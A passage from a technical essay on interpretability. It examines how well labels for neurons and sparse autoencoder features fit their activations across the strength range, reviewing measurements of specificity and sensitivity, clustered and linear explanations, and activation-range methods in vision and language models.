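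The essay also objects to how Anthropic displayed the examples. The public page for each feature shows samples from evenly spaced activation intervals without giving the share of firings in each. A reader sees roughly as many strong examples as weak ones and could easily conclude that the feature is usually about the bridge. The essay suggests printing the share next to each interval, which would take almost no effort and fix most of this problem.

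### How far to trust the grades

A model is an imperfect judge, and Templeton and colleagues checked a number of the grades by hand to make sure that Claude generally handled the examples correctly. Random grading errors are unlikely to explain the decline. Suppose a grader recognises the concept in 95% of the texts that contain it and wrongly sees it in 10% of those that don't. If true specificity is s, the measured figure will be

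0.95·s + 0.10·(1 − s)

A true specificity of 98% is then measured as 93%, and a true 25% as 31%. If the grader is equally accurate at every strength, its errors shrink the gap in specificity between strong and weak activations but can't create one.

Grading errors that depend on activation strength are a bigger worry. Weak activations may involve subtle instances of a concept, like the faint curves that a person had trouble seeing in photographs, and a grader that misses them would make the feature look less specific at weak activations than it is. But a grader that knows the proposed label may find a connection in almost any text, which would have the opposite effect. It would be hard to tell which effect is larger without weak examples that several people had graded independently.

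The number of strong examples may matter too. If the 1,000 activations were a random sample from a unit like the exponential one in the first section, only about ten would lie in the upper half of its range. Even if all ten fit the label, they would be weaker evidence than hundreds of examples that did.

Templeton and colleagues chose the four features because they had straightforward interpretations, which made the automated grading more reliable, and they don't present them as representative. They also applied the rubric to randomly chosen features and found these significantly more specific than randomly chosen neurons from the preceding layer, which suggests that the method's advantage over neurons is not limited to hand-picked cases. But most neurons are not very specific, so a feature can be more specific than they are even if its label fits only a minority of its activations.

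### Newer measurements, mostly of something else

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved away from plots of this kind. The closest successor is *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), which uses no labels. It ranks a feature's firings by strength, divides them into tenths, and draws four examples from one tenth. It then adds an "intruder", a text on which the feature doesn't fire, and asks a language model to find the intruder among the five, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The paper applies this test to autoencoders for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and reports accuracy separately for each tenth.

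The test can reveal when a feature's weak activations have no pattern, and it doesn't need a proxy or a good label. However, it can't show whether weak and strong activations share the same pattern, because all four examples come from the same tenth. A feature that fired strongly on bridges and weakly on cheese could score perfectly in every tenth. High accuracy at low activations therefore would not show that a label based on the strongest examples still applies there.

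*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same kind of test on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. The activation range was divided into ten bands, with six trials in each band that had enough examples. The median was 42 trials per feature, so a typical feature had trials in seven bands. A feature counted as interpretable if its mean accuracy was at least 50%. With perfect accuracy in the three strongest bands and pure guessing in the other four, a typical feature would average 54% and pass. The mean therefore can't show where in the range the pattern stops, even though the trials sample the whole range.

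The evaluation in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) still covers only the strong end of the activation range. A model classifies each of 1,000 features from ten typical strong activations, and a feature can pass if six of the ten share a concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) instead lists the 80 units with the highest mean activation for each of several concepts and counts how many appear on more than one list. Autoencoder features overlapped less than the original model's neurons, though some still appeared on several lists. A unit could have a mean of 1 by firing at 1 on every token or at 100 on one token in a hundred, so this comparison doesn't show at which activation strengths the overlap occurs.

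The shortage of such measurements affects people who use features to analyze text. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes using features to measure what collections of text are about. By default, it ignores how strongly a feature fires, on the grounds that activation strength is not yet well understood. This is reasonable given the evidence, but it makes specificity over all firings the relevant figure. If any activation above zero counted as a sign of Arabic script, the 2023 feature would be wrong on 19% of the tokens it flagged, compared with 2% at a threshold of 5.

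Labels can fit poorly at lower activations even when the concept is chosen before the direction is found. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) studies concept vectors, which are directions derived from examples already marked as containing a concept. For the concept of joy in a version of Llama 3.2, some tokens marked as joyful had clearly high activations, but a substantial portion fell within the range of tokens without joy. Across concepts, even at the best depth in the model, an average of only about 40% of the activations on marked tokens stood out from those on unmarked tokens. A high activation was good evidence of the concept, but a moderate one could easily have come from a token without it. Choosing labels from the top examples therefore can't fully explain why they fit poorly at lower activations.

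## Sensitivity: whether the unit fires when the concept is present

Researchers can measure specificity from a unit's firings, which are easy to collect, but to measure sensitivity they have to start with examples of the concept. If a researcher looked for Arabic only among the tokens on which an Arabic feature fired, the feature would score 100% however much Arabic it missed. Researchers therefore have to draw the sample from another source and use something other than the unit to identify which texts contain the concept.

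Sensitivity is hard to measure when the concept is rare or vague. Finding a rare concept in ordinary text means searching a huge amount of it, and even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as in the curve study. Researchers can instead write new text about the concept, but they will tend to choose obvious examples. Templeton and colleagues gave this bias as one reason they had no rigorous measure of sensitivity. They did run one basic check, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every version. This is encouraging, but a sentence that defines the bridge is a very easy case.

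### What the Arabic feature misses

The Arabic script feature from the previous section shows how misses arise. In the random examples that Bricken and colleagues examined, it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where another feature specific to Arabic script fired instead. It also does not fire on the first token of a letter split across tokens, but a different feature does. In all these cases the autoencoder detected the Arabic through features other than the one labeled "Arabic script".

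Sensitivity also depends on what counts as one occurrence. In a text where every letter took two tokens, a feature that fired only on the second token of each letter would have a sensitivity of 50% per token and 100% per letter.

Instead of a sensitivity figure, Bricken and colleagues reported the correlation between each feature's activation and its proxy, which for Arabic they computed over 40 million tokens. They describe correlation as a joint measure of sensitivity and specificity that also takes the size of the activation into account. If the proxy and the unit were both simply on or off, and both rarely on, the relationship would be

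correlation ≈ √(sensitivity × specificity)

A correlation of 0.71 could then come from a unit that fires on half of the concept's occurrences and on nothing else, or from one that fires on every occurrence and equally often on other things. It could also come from variation in strength. A unit that fired on every occurrence and nothing else would have a correlation of about 0.71 with an on/off proxy if its strengths followed the exponential distribution from the first section.

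| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Likely reasons it is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy misses DNA written with spaces or punctuation, and the feature can start a few tokens late |
| Arabic | 0.74 | Other features respond to "al-" and to the first halves of split letters |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | Another feature responds to the first halves of split letters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also accepts hexadecimal, which has its own feature |

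For Arabic, putting the correlation of 0.74 and the overall specificity of 81% into the formula gives a sensitivity of about 68%. The true figure could be higher, because variation in strength lowers the correlation, or lower, because false firings that are mostly weak reduce the correlation less than the on/off formula assumes.

The table does not rank sensitivity either. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low base64 figure mostly to the proxy, although the feature also skips single digits inside base64 strings, where another feature fires. DNA has the highest correlation and is the only one of the four concepts with a single feature devoted to it, so no other feature covers part of the concept.

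### A broad label or a gap

When a unit doesn't fire on its labelled concept, the label may be too broad, or the unit may miss some cases of the concept. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" was too broad, but it still got a high score under simulation scoring. If those two phrases made up 5% of all uses of "stop", the feature's sensitivity to that label would be at most 5%, though its sensitivity to "stop after don't or can't" could be close to 100%. Gao and colleagues found that this problem gets worse in larger autoencoders, whose features are more specific.

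To tell an overly broad label from a gap in the unit, a researcher can compare the misses with the firings. If the misses share a property that the firings lack, such as having no "don't" or "can't" before "stop", a narrower label should predict the unit's behaviour on new text. If nothing relevant separates them, the unit has a gap. The distinction is partly a matter of degree, because a label can always list exceptions. "Arabic script except the prefix al-" would be more accurate than "Arabic script", but the exception reflects how this autoencoder happened to split Arabic script among its features.

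The most direct early test of labels didn't try to separate these causes. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated each label as a claim that a neuron fires on all inputs that refer to a concept and only on those. They tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. They drew these at random from the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the collection.

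To test the "all" half of the claim, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them in sentences. To test the "only" half, the team searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fit the label. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their labels (sensitivity), and 50% of the inputs that activated them fit the label (specificity). These are poor results for the labels that looked best, and among these 300, higher simulation scores weren't associated with better results (the correlation was −0.1).

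A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, labelled as responding to colour words, fired in a sentence about violet and pink but not on "magenta", which the model's tokenizer splits in two. "Days of the week" might be too broad a label for a neuron that responds to only a few particular days, and testing all seven would be an easy check. The colour neuron seems more likely to have missed an instance of the concept its label describes.

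Huang and colleagues also explain how such labels can get high scores. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The original scoring used five top-activating examples and five random ones. If one random text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score. A test that included both years equally often would show a sensitivity of 50%.

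That makes their test much better at finding misses, but sensitivity on ordinary text would differ from 64%. GPT-3.5's list weights rare and common words equally, so a neuron that responds only to the common words would do better in practice. The labels are also often vague. More than 30% of the full collection contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether a label such as "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food. The team excluded ambiguous sentences from the test, which is fair but leaves out some of the cases that would trouble a user.

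Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to measure sensitivity on ordinary text. Claude rated how relevant each of four concepts was to 160,000 passages of 128 tokens, and the researchers checked whether the matching features from Templeton and colleagues' work fired in the passages with the highest ratings. Too few passages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three features, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, did not fire in most of the passages where their concept was present, even though one active token anywhere in a passage counted as firing.

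At least some of these misses probably occur because the labels are broader than what the features respond to. The strongest examples for the brain sciences feature include people recommending neuroscience books and asking whether to study the subject, but the feature missed a technical description of how nerve fibres grow. The tourist attractions feature fires strongly on people talking about places to visit, but it missed a narrated history of Angkor Wat. Another feature, which responds to the history of tourist attractions, fired in every passage that Claude rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for that concept.

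The researchers also found a feature that fired near the word "brain" where the brain sciences feature often did not. They concluded that one feature's sensitivity is weak evidence of how well the whole autoencoder captures a concept. But they couldn't find features to account for every clear instance, so other features may not explain all the misses. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

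### Testing a feature without its label

If a test uses the label to find or write its texts, a broad label will always make the feature seem to miss texts it should fire on. Tian and colleagues avoided this by leaving the label out. For each feature, they collected the ten short texts on which it fired most strongly and five more drawn with a preference for strong activations. They marked the tokens that made the feature fire and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the same properties. A feature's sensitivity score was the share of new texts on which it fired. In preliminary experiments, adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think this happened because the labels were sometimes too general, which fits what Gao and colleagues found.

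The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Chance may explain some of the 82, because a feature that fires on 70% of texts containing its concept has about a 15% probability of firing on five or fewer out of ten. It would fire on two or fewer only about once in 600 tries, so chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 23.

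The generated texts could have been bad imitations, so people rated them without knowing which texts were real. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. This is good evidence that most of the failures are gaps in the feature's firing rather than the result of overly broad labels, at least for any label that a person could infer from the examples. A feature could still depend on some pattern that the raters didn't notice. Three of the eight interpretable features with a score of zero may have failed because the generated texts began with the words meant to activate them, which left no earlier context.

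The share of features with gaps could be quite different in the whole autoencoder. The team excluded 79% of the features they sampled, because these either fired too rarely to provide 15 examples or often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This filtering was sensible, because otherwise a low score might only mean that the text was too short, but it favours common features that need little context.

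Larger autoencoders also had lower average sensitivity, even though their features tend to look more interpretable. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption. Because autoencoders are trained to keep few features active, a general "math" feature may stop firing on algebra once there is a separate "algebra" feature. The general feature's top-activating examples would not show this exception.

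These scores provide little information about the weak end of the activation range. Most of the 15 examples are strong activations, so the test measures whether a feature fires on text that resembles its strongest examples. It also counts any activation above zero as a success, so a feature that fired strongly on its original examples and faintly on all the new ones would get a perfect score. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study activation strength.

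### The same sentence in another script

Serbian offers a cleaner way to look for gaps in sensitivity, because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one to the other without changing the words. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses 300 sentences in English, Russian and both scripts of Serbian, plus reworded versions that native speakers checked. Changing only the script had the smallest effect on which features fired in Gemma-3-27B. On average, the two Serbian versions shared 73% of the features that fired on either one. The figure was 63% for an English sentence and its rewording, and 50% for Serbian and Russian versions in the same script.

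The study tested labels that described a topic or meaning. It selected features with such labels that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, then measured how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Version of the sentence | Misses at layer 16 | Misses at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
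| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |
| Unrelated sentence, Serbian Cyrillic | 77.6% | 96.3% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was about four times the rate for reworded English. That overstates the effect of language, because the study chose features that had already fired on the English and Russian sentences. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. Their miss rates were almost equal at layer 16, but at layer 53 the rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times the rate for Latin. The study suggests this is because the model was trained on less Serbian Cyrillic, which is plausible, but it didn't test this directly.

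The study can't show whether a feature's response weakens gradually from one version to the next, because it records only whether each feature is above zero at the last token of the sentence. A feature that fired on an earlier word and then stopped counts as a miss. The features use JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero, and in one layer a drop of about 40% would push the median active feature below its threshold. Some of the misses could therefore be features that weakened only moderately. Recording the values before the threshold is applied would show whether they were, and comparing strengths where the feature did fire would show whether those responses were weaker too.

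In a manual check of 60 misses, the labels described the top-activating examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. These percentages are rough, because one person made the judgements and could see which script each feature had missed. An "airport" feature missed a Cyrillic sentence which mentions that Timbuktu has an airport, which is clearly a gap. An "emergency preparedness" feature missed a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, where the label doesn't really fit. Both features had fired on the same sentence in Serbian Latin. A better label might explain why the second feature responds to negotiations with prisoners, but no label that refers only to meaning could explain why it stops firing when the alphabet changes.

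## Neurons that respond to different concepts at different strengths

Specificity shows how often a label is wrong at a given activation strength, but not what the unit responds to instead. When a label fits only the strong activations, the weaker ones usually follow one of three patterns:

- **A weaker form of the same concept.** The curve detector fired weakly on curves that were too flat or slightly turned.
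- **A related concept.** The "Donald Trump" neuron responded less strongly to Mike Pence.
- **An unrelated concept.** A neuron might fire strongly on snowmobiles and weakly on teapots.

If a neuron also responds to a weaker form of the labeled concept, the label needs only a note that the match can be partial. If it also responds to a related concept, a broader label may cover both. An unrelated concept needs a separate label.

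### How soon people lose track of a unit

Oikarinen and Weng (2022) introduced a labelling method in *CLIP-Dissect* and made an early check of the activation range. The method uses CLIP, an image-and-text model, to score how well each of 20,000 common English words matches each image in a collection. It then labels a neuron with the word that best matches the images that activate it most strongly. Their preferred version uses only the top 100 images.

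They then took the most interpretable neurons from two image networks and drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% by activation. The labels matched the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% showed quite different concepts, only slightly related to the label. Colour labels held up better than labels for more complex concepts.

Part of this decline is unavoidable, as the paper acknowledges, because an image collection contains few examples of each complex concept. The validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. A perfect detector of one class would run out of matching images after the top 0.1%, so at most a tenth of its top 1% could fit the label. A label should still account for the other images, because they can activate a neuron moderately. Among the neurons whose activations Oikarinen and Weng list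 in their 2024 paper on linear explanations, four from one ResNet-50 layer still reached 30% to 41% of their maximum on the image at the edge of the top 1%.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested people's understanding of units without using labels. Online workers saw nine images with very high activations for a unit and nine with very low ones, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The study covered 767 units in nine networks and kept 76,000 responses after quality checks.

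In the easy version, the new images also came from the extremes, and workers chose correctly about 80% of the time. A person who knew the answer in 60% of trials and guessed in the rest would also score 80%. For two networks, the team then drew the new images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations and kept the original 18 examples as the guide. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further at the lower ones. With computer-generated feature visualizations as the guide, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. Units that people understood well at the extremes were not reliably easy in the harder versions.

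The harder task might be unfair if units behaved in a separate way on their strongest images. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that they don't, because the activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly. This is weak evidence, since a neuron that fired moderately on many dogs and strongly on a few snowmobiles could also have a smooth, single-peaked distribution. The two new images are also closer in activation in the harder task, so accuracy would probably fall somewhat even if the unit responded to one concept throughout. The experiment shows that strong examples are a poor guide to moderate activations, but it doesn't show which of the three patterns is responsible.

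### A separate formula for each part of the range

A researcher can find out what the weaker activations have in common by labeling each part of the range separately. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) does this by extending two methods that label only a channel's strongest activations. These are Network Dissection and its successor, Compositional Explanations, which joins several concepts with OR, AND or AND NOT.

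The new method works in four steps:

1. Collect all of a channel's non-zero activations across a set of annotated images.
2. Divide them into five clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups values so that each lies close to its group's average. Because activations are single numbers, each cluster is an interval, but the intervals need not be equally wide or hold equal numbers of activations.
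3. For each interval, mark the image locations where the activation falls inside it, then score every concept by its overlap with them, as Network Dissection does.
4. Keep the best few concepts, extend each with every other concept, and again keep the best few. Stop at formulas with three concepts.

An ordinary search of this kind calculated the exact overlap for about 40,000 formulas per channel and took over an hour for one range. La Rosa and colleagues first use the sizes and outlines of the annotated areas to estimate the highest overlap each formula could have. Their program skips any formula whose estimate is too low for it to be the best match, which reduces the exact calculations to 129 on average and the time to under two minutes.

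The table shows results for the last layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes. Specificity here is the share of marked locations that lie within the area the formula describes.

| Cluster | Formulas like those from an untrained network | Average specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 93% | 54% |
| 2 | 37% | 49% |
| 3 | 1% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0% | 22% |

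In the weakest cluster, the formulas are mostly combinations of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". La Rosa and colleagues also ran the method on untrained networks, which have not learned any concepts, and got colour formulas in every cluster. The search therefore seems to produce colour formulas when it finds no real pattern.

These formulas still have the highest specificity, because dark and blue areas cover much of almost any photograph. Language model features show the opposite trend, but there researchers tested a single label across the whole range. Here each interval has its own label, and the weakest interval has the vaguest label. A fairer measure would compare each specificity score with the share of all image locations that the formula covers.

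Colour formulas are tied to activations near zero rather than to low activations in general. In a layer of another network, DenseNet161, where activations can be negative, these formulas appeared in 95% of the middle clusters, which contain zero, and in 5% of the lowest and highest clusters. The method could still miss a real pattern near zero because it can only combine annotated concepts. For example, it would have no formula for the faint curves that made the curve detector fire.

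Above the weakest clusters, the formulas often progress from general concepts, such as buildings or sky, to more specific objects. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific contexts as activation rises. Weaker activations also tend to occur around the object that produces the strongest ones. If a channel's response to a car spreads a little beyond it, the surrounding road counts as a mismatch even though the car caused the response. Neuron 368 much more clearly responds to unrelated concepts, with windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation intervals.

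La Rosa and colleagues inspected the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the range. Earlier researchers had reported 31% when they looked only at the strongest activations. The figure could be higher even if weaker activations are no more mixed than strong ones. If each of five intervals independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 84% of units would have at least one such interval. La Rosa and colleagues also acknowledge that their judgements are subjective. Still, the 85% figure suggests that a single label rarely covers the whole range.

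### One weighted sum for the whole range

Five formulas of three concepts can add up to 15 concepts for one unit. Oikarinen and Weng considered this too hard to understand and proposed one weighted sum instead. Their linear explanation predicts a neuron's activation on an image x as

s(x) = w₁·P(concept 1 | x) + w₂·P(concept 2 | x) + …

Each P is the probability that the concept is present, and each weight w is how much the concept raises the predicted activation. Concepts that make the neuron fire more strongly get larger weights.

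The method first builds a matrix, P, with one row per concept and one column per image. The entry Pᵢⱼ is the probability that concept i is present in image j. One version fills the matrix from the dataset's own class labels, plus broader categories such as "dog", so every entry is 0 or 1. The other version uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP:

Pᵢⱼ = σ(a·(tᵢ·vⱼ) + a·b)

Here tᵢ and vⱼ are the lists of numbers that SigLIP produces for the concept's name and the image, and their product measures how well the two match. The function σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng chose the constants a and b to make the probabilities match ImageNet's labels as closely as possible. They preferred SigLIP to CLIP because SigLIP's training treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no question, and an image usually contains more than one concept. This version chooses from about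 8,400 concepts.

The next step records the neuron's activation on every image in a list, q. If the neuron is a channel, the method averages its activations over the image. It then looks for the weights w that minimise

‖wᵀP − qᵀ‖² + λ·(0.99·Σ|wᵢ| + 0.005·Σwᵢ²)

The first term is the squared prediction error, summed over all the training images and not just those that activate the neuron most strongly. The second term penalises large weights and drives most of them to exactly zero, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. This method is called sparse regression. Oikarinen and Weng found it hard to reliably reduce the number of concepts to about five this way, so they use the result as the starting point for a greedy search.

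The search starts with no concepts. In each round, it takes the ten unused candidates with the largest regression weights and tries adding each one to the concepts already chosen. For each trial, it refits the weights without the penalty and measures the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out images. It keeps the candidate with the highest correlation, and stops at ten concepts or when no candidate raises the correlation by at least 0.02. A neuron with a simple role can therefore get a one-concept label. Because it tries candidates with the largest positive weights first, the search favours concepts that raise the activation over those that lower it.

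One ResNet-50 neuron has this explanation:

2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47

The formula predicts an activation of 2.92 for a photograph of a decapod crustacean, such as a lobster or crab, 1.77 for a flute and 0.47 for an image with neither. The neuron's strongest activation is above 6, more than twice the highest prediction for a single concept. With matrix entries of 0 or 1, the formula gives every lobster the same prediction, so it can't explain why the neuron responds more strongly to some than to others. CLIP-Dissect labelled this neuron "lobster", while Network Dissection and MILAN labelled it "hand" and "human hands". The crustacean and flute photographs may both show hands holding the objects, in which case the two concepts are more closely related than they look.

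### Snow, skis and dogs

Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of each of two neurons in the same layer of ResNet-50 into eight equally wide intervals. They then plotted the share of images in each interval that belonged to each class or broader category.

Neuron 140 responds mostly to birds, but different kinds of bird dominate at different activation strengths. A labeller who saw only the top-activating images might name one kind, which would be too narrow. The broader label "bird" would fit most of the activation range.

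Neuron 136 seems to have two roles. Its strongest activations come from snow and skiing, and its explanation starts with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. At lower activations it responds mostly to dog-like animals, but the older methods described only its response to snow.

The concepts look clearly unrelated, but the chart alone can't establish that they are. ImageNet gives each photograph one class, so a husky standing in snow counts as a dog even if the neuron responds only to the snow. In that case, the lower activations might reflect a weaker form of the same concept. Even if the neuron does respond to the animals, sled dogs would still be related to snow. Testing the neuron on photographs of dogs indoors and of snow without dogs would show which it responds to.

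### How well the weighted sums predict activations

Oikarinen and Weng compared methods using simulation scoring. They used a different version of SigLIP to predict each neuron's activations from its explanation, on 10,000 images that the method had not used. The images were a random sample, so most did not activate the neuron strongly. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and real activations for neurons in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer.

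| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 |
| Linear explanation, dataset labels | 0.29 |
| Linear explanation, SigLIP | 0.38 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in activation that a prediction accounts for. At a correlation of 0.38, the prediction accounts for about 14% of a neuron's variation, compared with 3.5% at CLIP-Dissect's average. This is a large improvement, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

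The SigLIP version may have had an advantage because a related model did the scoring. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the scorer with CLIP, the SigLIP version's average fell to 0.30 and CLIP-Dissect's to 0.17. The similarity between the models therefore probably accounts for some of the gap, but not most.

Much of the benefit of linear explanations seems to come from choosing concepts to fit the whole activation range, not just from naming more concepts. They average between four and five concepts on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the SigLIP version averages only 1.8 and still scores 0.35, about twice CLIP-Dissect's 0.17. On a larger vision transformer, it averages 1.5 concepts and scores 0.22, compared with CLIP-Dissect's 0.05.

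### Activation ranges in language models

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose that a language model's neurons also have a characteristic range for each concept. They took texts that people had already sorted into categories, such as world news, sports, business and science/technology. For every neuron and category, they calculated the mean activation μ and the standard deviation σ, and assigned the category the range

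from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

If the activations follow a normal distribution, this range contains about 99% of them. The assumption is reasonable because nearly all neurons in Llama-3.2-3B passed a test that allowed up to a 10% deviation from the normal curve. Unlike the units in earlier sections, these neurons can have negative activations and have no natural "off" state. Every text produces some activation value, so the question is whether different categories produce different values.

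Haider and colleagues illustrate the idea with two neurons. Texts near the centre of neuron 1525's science and technology range are about subjects such as microprocessors. Texts at the upper edge mix technology with business, as in a story about prices for Wi-Fi subscriptions. A story at the lower edge, about genetically altered "marathon" racers, combines science with sport. Neuron 2587 has a similar pattern around business news. However, the language model that identified these themes knew the category names and which part of the range each text came from. Using a grader without that information would better test whether the change in subject is real.

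The paper's appendix shows that the overlap between concepts depends heavily on the model and texts, although the abstract describes it as minimal. The table gives the share of comparisons between two categories in which the activations have little or a lot of overlap.

| Model and texts | Less than 25% overlap | More than 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, encyclopedia topics | 86% | 4% |
| BERT, emotions | 56% | 12% |
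| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 27% | 24% |
| Llama, news topics | 18% | 28% |
| Llama, emotions | 4% | 42% |

BERT, an older language model, separated the categories better than Llama, perhaps because BERT had received extra training on these tasks and Llama had not. GPT-2, which had also received extra training, fell between the two. In Llama, therefore, a neuron's activation range for one emotion is often weak evidence of which emotion is present.

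Activation ranges can be ambiguous even when categories differ in their average activations. If two equally common categories have normal distributions of the same width, with means one standard deviation apart, their ranges overlap by 80%. Even an activation exactly at the first category's mean has only a 62% chance of coming from that category. Naming the most likely concept in each range would therefore produce many errors.

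Sparse autoencoder features separate categories better than the neurons they replace. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* measures this with a separability score. It estimates the distribution of a unit's activations for each of k categories, then compares the spread of the combined distribution with the average spread of the separate ones. With spread measured as entropy, H, the score is

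√( (H(combined) − average H(separate)) / log₂ k )

A score of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap at all. Averaged over units in Gemma 2 2B, the scores were:

| Texts | Original neurons | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

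If the categories are equally common, the square of the score is the share of uncertainty about the category that knowing the activation removes. At the average score on news topics, that share is about 13% for the original neurons and about 50% for the larger autoencoder's features. On emotions, it rises only from 10% to 20%.

Some of the increase may come from features that rarely fire. The method gives a unit a perfect score if all its activations come from one category, so a feature that fired on only one text would automatically get a perfect score. The paper's plots also show autoencoder features whose activations for different news topics overlap completely.

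A neuron can have a high separability score even if no single label fits its whole range. One that fired weakly on sports, moderately on business and strongly on science, with no overlap, would get a perfect score. The paper argues that a neuron with clearly separated responses may still count as monosemantic. That makes sense for someone who can look up what each exact activation means. But a label based on the strongest examples would be "science", which would be wrong for both weaker ranges.

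### How many concepts a label can hold

A longer label can describe more of a unit's behaviour, but people have to be able to use it. A clustered explanation has five formulas, but it at least shows which concepts belong to which part of the activation range. Using more than five clusters adds little, since La Rosa and colleagues found that fewer than about 30% of the resulting labels were new.

A weighted sum is shorter, but readers have to work out the ranges from the weights, and it doesn't show how often each concept occurs. Neuron 136 has large weights on snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but it could still fire more often on dogs. ImageNet's validation set has about 6,000 images of dogs and only 150 in the three classes that match those snow concepts. If the neuron fired on just one dog image in ten, dogs would account for 600 firings and the three classes for at most 150. Readers would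 need these counts as well as the weights to know what a typical firing means.

Each extra concept also helps less than the one before. On ResNet-50, a simpler version of the SigLIP method that skips the greedy search had an average correlation of 0.355 with four concepts and 0.377 with five. That gain may be worthwhile for a program that predicts activations, but many readers would probably prefer the shorter label.

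The best length for a label depends partly on which pattern the weaker activations follow. "Birds" is short and covers most of neuron 140's range. "Snow sports when strong, dog-like animals when weaker" is still readable and shows how neuron 136's response changes. Neuron 368 is harder to summarise. A list of windmills, closets and amusement parks may be accurate for the images that researchers examined, but it does little to help a reader predict what else would make the neuron fire.

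## Why labels fit worse at weak activations

Labels usually fit strong activations better than weak ones, and several different causes could produce this pattern. Bricken and colleagues suggested that their Arabic feature might fire weakly on other text because their proxy for Arabic script was imperfect, because the model was unsure which script it was reading, or because the autoencoder had too few features, so that the missing ones showed up as weak activations of the others. Templeton and colleagues added that a feature might respond weakly to related ideas, that its label might be slightly wrong, or that features with overlapping directions might interfere with each other. A neuron or feature could also have a real second function.

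The right response to a poor fit depends on its cause. If the proxy is wrong or the model is unsure, the label is still true. If the unit responds to related cases or the label is slightly off, better wording may be enough. A badly placed direction, interference or a second function is a problem with the unit itself.

### When the label is still true

If the proxy or grader is wrong, a careful reader who re-judges the weak firings should find the concept in most of them. This happened with the DNA feature, whose proxy rejected sequences that contained spaces. Bricken and colleagues noticed the Arabic feature firing on a newline, which its proxy rejects, as it does spaces. A program could easily count how many of the rejected tokens lie within a few tokens of an Arabic letter. If nearly all of the weakly activating ones do, the proxy is probably too strict. If most of them lie in Russian or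 English text, the feature is firing on something else.

Grading can also make a label seem to fit worse than it does. The rubric that Templeton and colleagues gave Claude lowers the grade when the concept is near the activating text rather than in it, so a feature that fires a few tokens late loses points even if it is responding to the concept.

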